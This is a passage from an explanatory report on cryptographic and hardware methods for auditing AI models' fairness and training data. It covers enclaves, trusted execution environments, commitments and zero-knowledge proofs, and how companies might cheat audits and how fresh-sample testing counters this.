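Experts in a court's inspection room can read the data and notice something they were not looking for, but an auditor who sees only dummy data has to think of each check in advance. Random résumés, for example, would not show that most applicants with career breaks are women. The Bennett Institute regards this limit as an advantage for medical research, because researchers have to decide what they are testing before they see any results, but it makes unknown biases harder for an auditor to find.

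OpenSAFELY's rules would also need to change. Its *Permitted Methods Policy* bans neural networks, random forests and language models without special permission, partly because their outputs are hard to check. An auditor would need that permission to retrain the résumé model with the South office's records left out, or to use a language model to sort documents by dialect. Genomics England, which runs an enclave for genetic data, lets researchers train models inside it and take out test statistics, but not the models. The same arrangement would suit an auditor, who needs only the statistics.

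A harder problem is that a company under audit has an obvious reason to alter its data, whereas doctors keep records to treat patients and have little reason to alter them before a study. If the company runs the enclave, it can load a different dataset or reject programs whose results it might not like. An independent operator could stop it from rejecting programs, but the company would still supply the data.

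Technology companies have tried remote auditing. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes software that lets an outside researcher test a program on mock data. The company's staff must approve the program before it runs on the real data. Researchers used the software to study recommendation systems at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion, in a project of the Christchurch Call, a partnership of governments and technology companies against terrorist content online. The trial showed that a company can answer outsiders' questions without handing over its data. But the companies took part voluntarily, and their staff could reject a program.

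### Trusted execution environments

An auditor who sends a program to the company's computers also needs to know that the company ran it. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that protects a computation from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Most phones use one to protect the face or fingerprint data that unlocks them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes how server processors and Nvidia's AI chips now offer the same protection.

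The processor can also produce a signed report, called an attestation. It computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs it together with the program's output, using a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor can verify the signature from anywhere. If the program also outputs a fingerprint of the dataset, the report shows that a particular program, run on a particular dataset, produced an impact ratio of 0.67, but it does not show that the dataset is the real one.

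The main advantage is speed. Allen and colleagues report that the protection slows a language model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and barely slows one with 70 billion. A company could also train a model inside such an environment and get a signed report of which data it used, though moving large amounts of data in and out slows the work.

In return, the auditor has to trust the hardware. A manufacturer that colluded with a spy agency could sign false reports. Chips also have design flaws. One, called ÆPIC Leak, let an attacker extract secrets and forge reports using software alone. The server versions do not protect against physical tampering, because their designers gave up some of that protection for speed.

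Physical tampering matters more in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing, where customers usually trust the cloud company to guard its buildings. If the company under audit owns the machine, it has both the most reason to tamper with it and physical access to it. Running the audit in another company's data centre would reduce this risk. Allen and colleagues point to recent work that adds to the report evidence of which machine produced it and whether that machine is in a secured building.

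### Commitments

A company can also prevent itself from swapping its data by publishing a commitment, a short value that fixes the dataset without revealing it. This requires no special hardware.

The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string. If the résumé company publishes its data's string in January and shows the data to a judge in June, the judge can recompute the string and see whether the company has changed the data.

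A hash alone might not keep a short record secret. Someone who knew that a record contained only a person's name, sex and result could hash "hired" and "rejected" versions and see which matched. The company therefore attaches a long random number to each record before hashing it, which makes guessing impractical.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment binds the company to one version of the data but doesn't prove anything about its contents. The company needs a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about the hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

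In a classic example, Anna has a red ball and a green ball, which look the same to her colour-blind friend Ben. She wants to convince him that they are different without telling him which is which. Ben puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be (1/2)²⁰, less than one in a million. Ben ends up convinced that the balls differ, but he still does not know which is red.

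Proofs about data also rely on random questions that a cheat would almost certainly fail. Suppose that for each applicant *i*, the hidden value *sᵢ* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and *hᵢ* is 1 if the company hired the applicant and 0 if it did not. The company has to prove that its committed records satisfy these equations:

- *sᵢ*(1 − *sᵢ*) = 0 and *hᵢ*(1 − *hᵢ*) = 0 for every applicant, so that each value can only be 0 or 1
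- Σ *sᵢ* = 4,000, the number of women
- Σ *sᵢhᵢ* = 800, the number of women hired
- Σ (1 − *sᵢ*)*hᵢ* = 1,800, the number of men hired

Software turns the equations into a claim that two very long polynomials are identical, then compares them at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a million and there are 10⁷⁰ points to choose from, a false claim passes with a probability of at most 10⁻⁶⁴. Because one point is enough, checking a proof can take milliseconds even when producing it takes hours. In practice, a hash function chooses the point, so the company can publish the proof once and anyone can check it later.

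The company could keep even the counts secret and prove only that its impact ratio is at least 0.8. These systems handle multiplication much more easily than division, so the condition becomes

5 × (women hired) × (all men) ≥ 4 × (men hired) × (all women)

With the résumé data, the left side is 5 × 800 × 6,000 = 24 million and the right side is 4 × 1,800 × 4,000 = 28.8 million. The statement is false, so the company cannot produce a valid proof of it.

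### ZKAudit, step by step

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, combined commitments and zero-knowledge proofs in a system called ZKAudit. It covers both the data and the model that learned from them. The résumé company would use it like this:

1. The company commits to each of the 10,000 applications and publishes the commitments. The records include the sex column, although the model will not use it.
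2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which the model sees the applications, so that the company cannot manipulate the model by choosing the order.
3. The company trains the model from a random or publicly known starting point. For each batch of applications, it proves that it calculated the model's errors and adjusted the parameters correctly.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the finished model.
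5. An auditor sends a question in the form of a program, such as one that calculates the impact ratio in the hiring records.
6. The company runs the program on the committed data and publishes the answer, 0.67, with a proof that it is correct.

Anyone can check the proofs, so the public does not have to trust the auditor. The auditor could also ask for the impact ratio of the model's decisions. Together with the answer about the data, that ratio would show whether the model had learned the pattern in the data, which normally requires access to both the model and the data.

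Outsiders also learn the number of records and the model's architecture (its general design), but not its parameters. The proofs don't stop an auditor from learning about one person by comparing two totals, so the company would have to refuse some questions or add noise to the answers, as in differential privacy. But the company could then refuse awkward questions too, so a law that relied on ZKAudit would have to specify which questions companies must answer.

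### What the proofs cost

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZKAudit on a small film recommender and on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters at full size. Proving one training step on a single image took between 26 and 328 seconds, depending on the settings, while checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. They estimate that a company could prove a whole training run for as little as $282 if it accepted a slightly less accurate model.

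Answering a question about demographic disparity in a set of 1,020 pictures cost $108, or about 10 cents per picture. The pictures were of flowers, but the calculation would be the same for pictures of people. At that price, answering a question about all 365 million documents in C4 would cost $36.5 million. A random sample of 3,000 documents would cost only $300, and the commitments would prevent the developer from choosing which documents went into it.

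The most expensive audit, at $8,456, compared two versions of the film recommender and required proof of both training runs. An audit of this kind could let people outside the company, and no longer only its own staff, find out whether the résumé model would still favour men if it had been trained without the South office's records.

Simple statistics are already practical to prove. *ZK-SR117 (2026)* describes a test on 32,768 real American mortgage applications from 2022. The test measured the difference between two groups' approval rates in 32 batches, and each proof took less than four seconds. The combined result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true figure.

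### Proving fairness for larger models

One way to prove that a model is fair is to run it on many people and prove that the model really made each decision, but this is slow. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) estimate in *FAIRZK* that an earlier system of this kind would need 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for a network with 62,000 parameters. Their own system, FairZK, uses the model's parameters and a few statistics about each group, which can come from a census, so it doesn't have to run the model on anyone.

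The résumé model whose only input was career breaks shows how this is possible. It selects 27.0% of applicants without a break and 21.6% of those with one, so a break lowers an applicant's chance by 5.4 percentage points. Among the applicants, 40% of women and 5% of men have taken a break. The gap between the sexes is therefore

5.4 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 1.9 percentage points

which matches the selection rates of 26.8% for men and 24.9% for women. The calculation needs the model and two averages, but no individual records.

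Neural networks are more complicated, because each layer can enlarge the differences between groups. FairZK calculates the most each layer could enlarge them, which gives an upper limit on the gap between the groups' average outputs. It proved such a limit for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The actual gap could be smaller than the limit, so a model could be fairer than its proof suggests.

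Similar average scores also do not guarantee similar outcomes when a company uses the scores. The career-break model's average scores differ by only 1.9 points, so it could pass a test like FairZK's. But when the company shortlisted the highest-scoring applicants, the impact ratio fell to 0.63.

Language models are much larger. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a company commits to its model before an auditor chooses some test texts. The company then proves how well the model predicts them. An auditor could choose texts in African American English and in standard English to see whether the model predicts one less well. The proof does not cover the training data, which is a large part of why it is much faster.

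| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training step on one image | About 3.5 million | Up to 328 seconds |
| FairZK | A limit on the gap between groups | 47 million | 343 seconds |
| zkLLM, an earlier system that Zhang and colleagues describe | One output of a language model | 13 billion | 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | How well a model predicts chosen texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds, for the main operations only |

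The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an open Chinese model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is 77 times as many as the largest model in the table and more than 20,000 times as many as the one in FairZK's test.

Proving how a large model was trained is much further off. Liang and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of a small image network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Allen and colleagues explain that training is harder to prove than a single output because it takes so long, each step depends on the one before, and much of it is random. For now, a trusted execution environment is the more realistic way to show which data a large model was trained on, if people trust the chip's manufacturer.

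### What a proof leaves open

A proof applies to the data the company committed to, which may not be the data it collected. If the résumé company leaves out 1,000 rejected women before committing, it can give a valid proof that its impact ratio is 0.89. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit does not protect against manipulated data.

Falsifying labels has a bigger drawback for the company. If it changes the labels of 400 rejected women to "hired", it can prove an impact ratio of 1, but it must then train the model on the false labels, and the model will learn to select women more often. To avoid this, the company would have to replace the audited model with its old one after the audit.

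Applicants could help expose missing or altered records. The company could be required to give each applicant the random number it attached to her record. She could then hash the record herself and look for the result in the published list. If the company left out 1,000 of the 3,200 women it rejected, a rejected woman who checked would have a 31% chance of finding her record missing. If ten such women checked, there would be only a 2% chance that all of them found their records.

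Digital signatures from the original source could also help. Allen and colleagues describe tools called oracles, which can prove that a document came unaltered from a particular website, such as a hospital's patient portal or, in this case, a job site. They cannot prove that the information on the website is correct.

A proof can also be valid for a number that means little. The makers of the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have proved that it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, even though cost was a poor measure of illness. In the mortgage test, a placeholder code in the data looked like an extreme value and distorted the fairness figure. The researchers found the error and published their rules for cleaning the data. If they had missed it, the proofs would still have been valid, but for the wrong figure.

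### A certified model can behave differently in use

A model can pass a cryptographic audit and then behave differently with new people, even when the data are real and the measure is sensible. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest company could arrange this. One of the paper's models passed an audit that required 99% accuracy, but was right less than 30% of the time on new examples from the same population. Others showed almost no gap between men and women in the audit and nearly the largest possible gap afterwards.

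The cryptography worked as intended in all these cases. Each proof correctly showed how the model performed on the audit data, but people wanted to know how it would perform on everyone else. Also proving that the company had trained the model correctly would not have helped.

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three were vulnerable as published. The other three did not fully specify how the auditor would choose the test data, but suggested using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable too. The common weakness was that a company could know the test data before it had to commit to a model.

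### Fix the model first, then test it on fresh data

The repair is to change the order of events:

1. The company commits to its finished model.
2. The auditor draws a new random sample from the population on which the company will use the model, and sends it to the company.
3. The company proves how the committed model performs on that sample.

The company cannot prepare the model for a sample that did not exist when it made the commitment. Unlike in an oblivious audit, the company can see the whole test, because it can no longer change the model.

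Luck and colleagues prove that this works and calculate how large the sample must be. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most *t*, and passes any model whose error rate on *n* fresh examples is at most *t* + *δ*, where *δ* is a small margin for chance. The probability that a sample misjudges the true error rate by more than *δ* is at most

2 × exp(−2*nδ*²)

With 10,000 examples and a margin of two percentage points, this is 2 × exp(−8), or about 0.07%. If *t* is 5%, the pass mark is 7%. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less will almost certainly pass, and one with a true error rate above 9% will almost certainly fail. Halving the margin to one point takes four times as many examples.

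The same approach works for selection rates. With 10,000 new applicants of each sex, the auditor would almost certainly measure each rate to within two percentage points and the gap between them to within four. This is easier than testing accuracy because the auditor needs to know only each applicant's sex, not who would have done the job well.

The auditor cannot reuse the sample, because the company has now seen it. Retries are also a risk. A bad model has at most a 0.07% chance of passing by luck, but if a company could secretly submit 1,000 bad models, the chance that at least one would pass might be almost 50%. The auditor should therefore count every attempt and publish the failures.

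Proofs for language models take a long time when the sample is large. At 131 seconds per text, proofs for 10,000 texts would take 15 days on the hardware Liang and colleagues used, if the company produced them one after another.

After the audit, the company still has to use the model that passed. With each decision, it could include a proof that the committed model made it, which is feasible for a small résumé model but far too slow for a busy chatbot. Allen and colleagues describe a check that adds only milliseconds. The company commits to all the intermediate values behind an answer, and the user's software checks a few of them along a random path through the network. This can catch a company that substitutes a cheaper model, but researchers have not yet shown that it can catch a company that fabricates the intermediate values.

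An auditor can establish how a model treats people by testing it on a fresh sample of applicants, but cannot check the training data this way, because the company chose that data before the auditor arrived. Luck and colleagues suggest that people could digitally sign their own records, so that a company could prove that each record came from a real person, but they leave open how to do this efficiently. The scheme would also require millions of people to have signing keys, and it would come too late for the text and images that companies have already collected.
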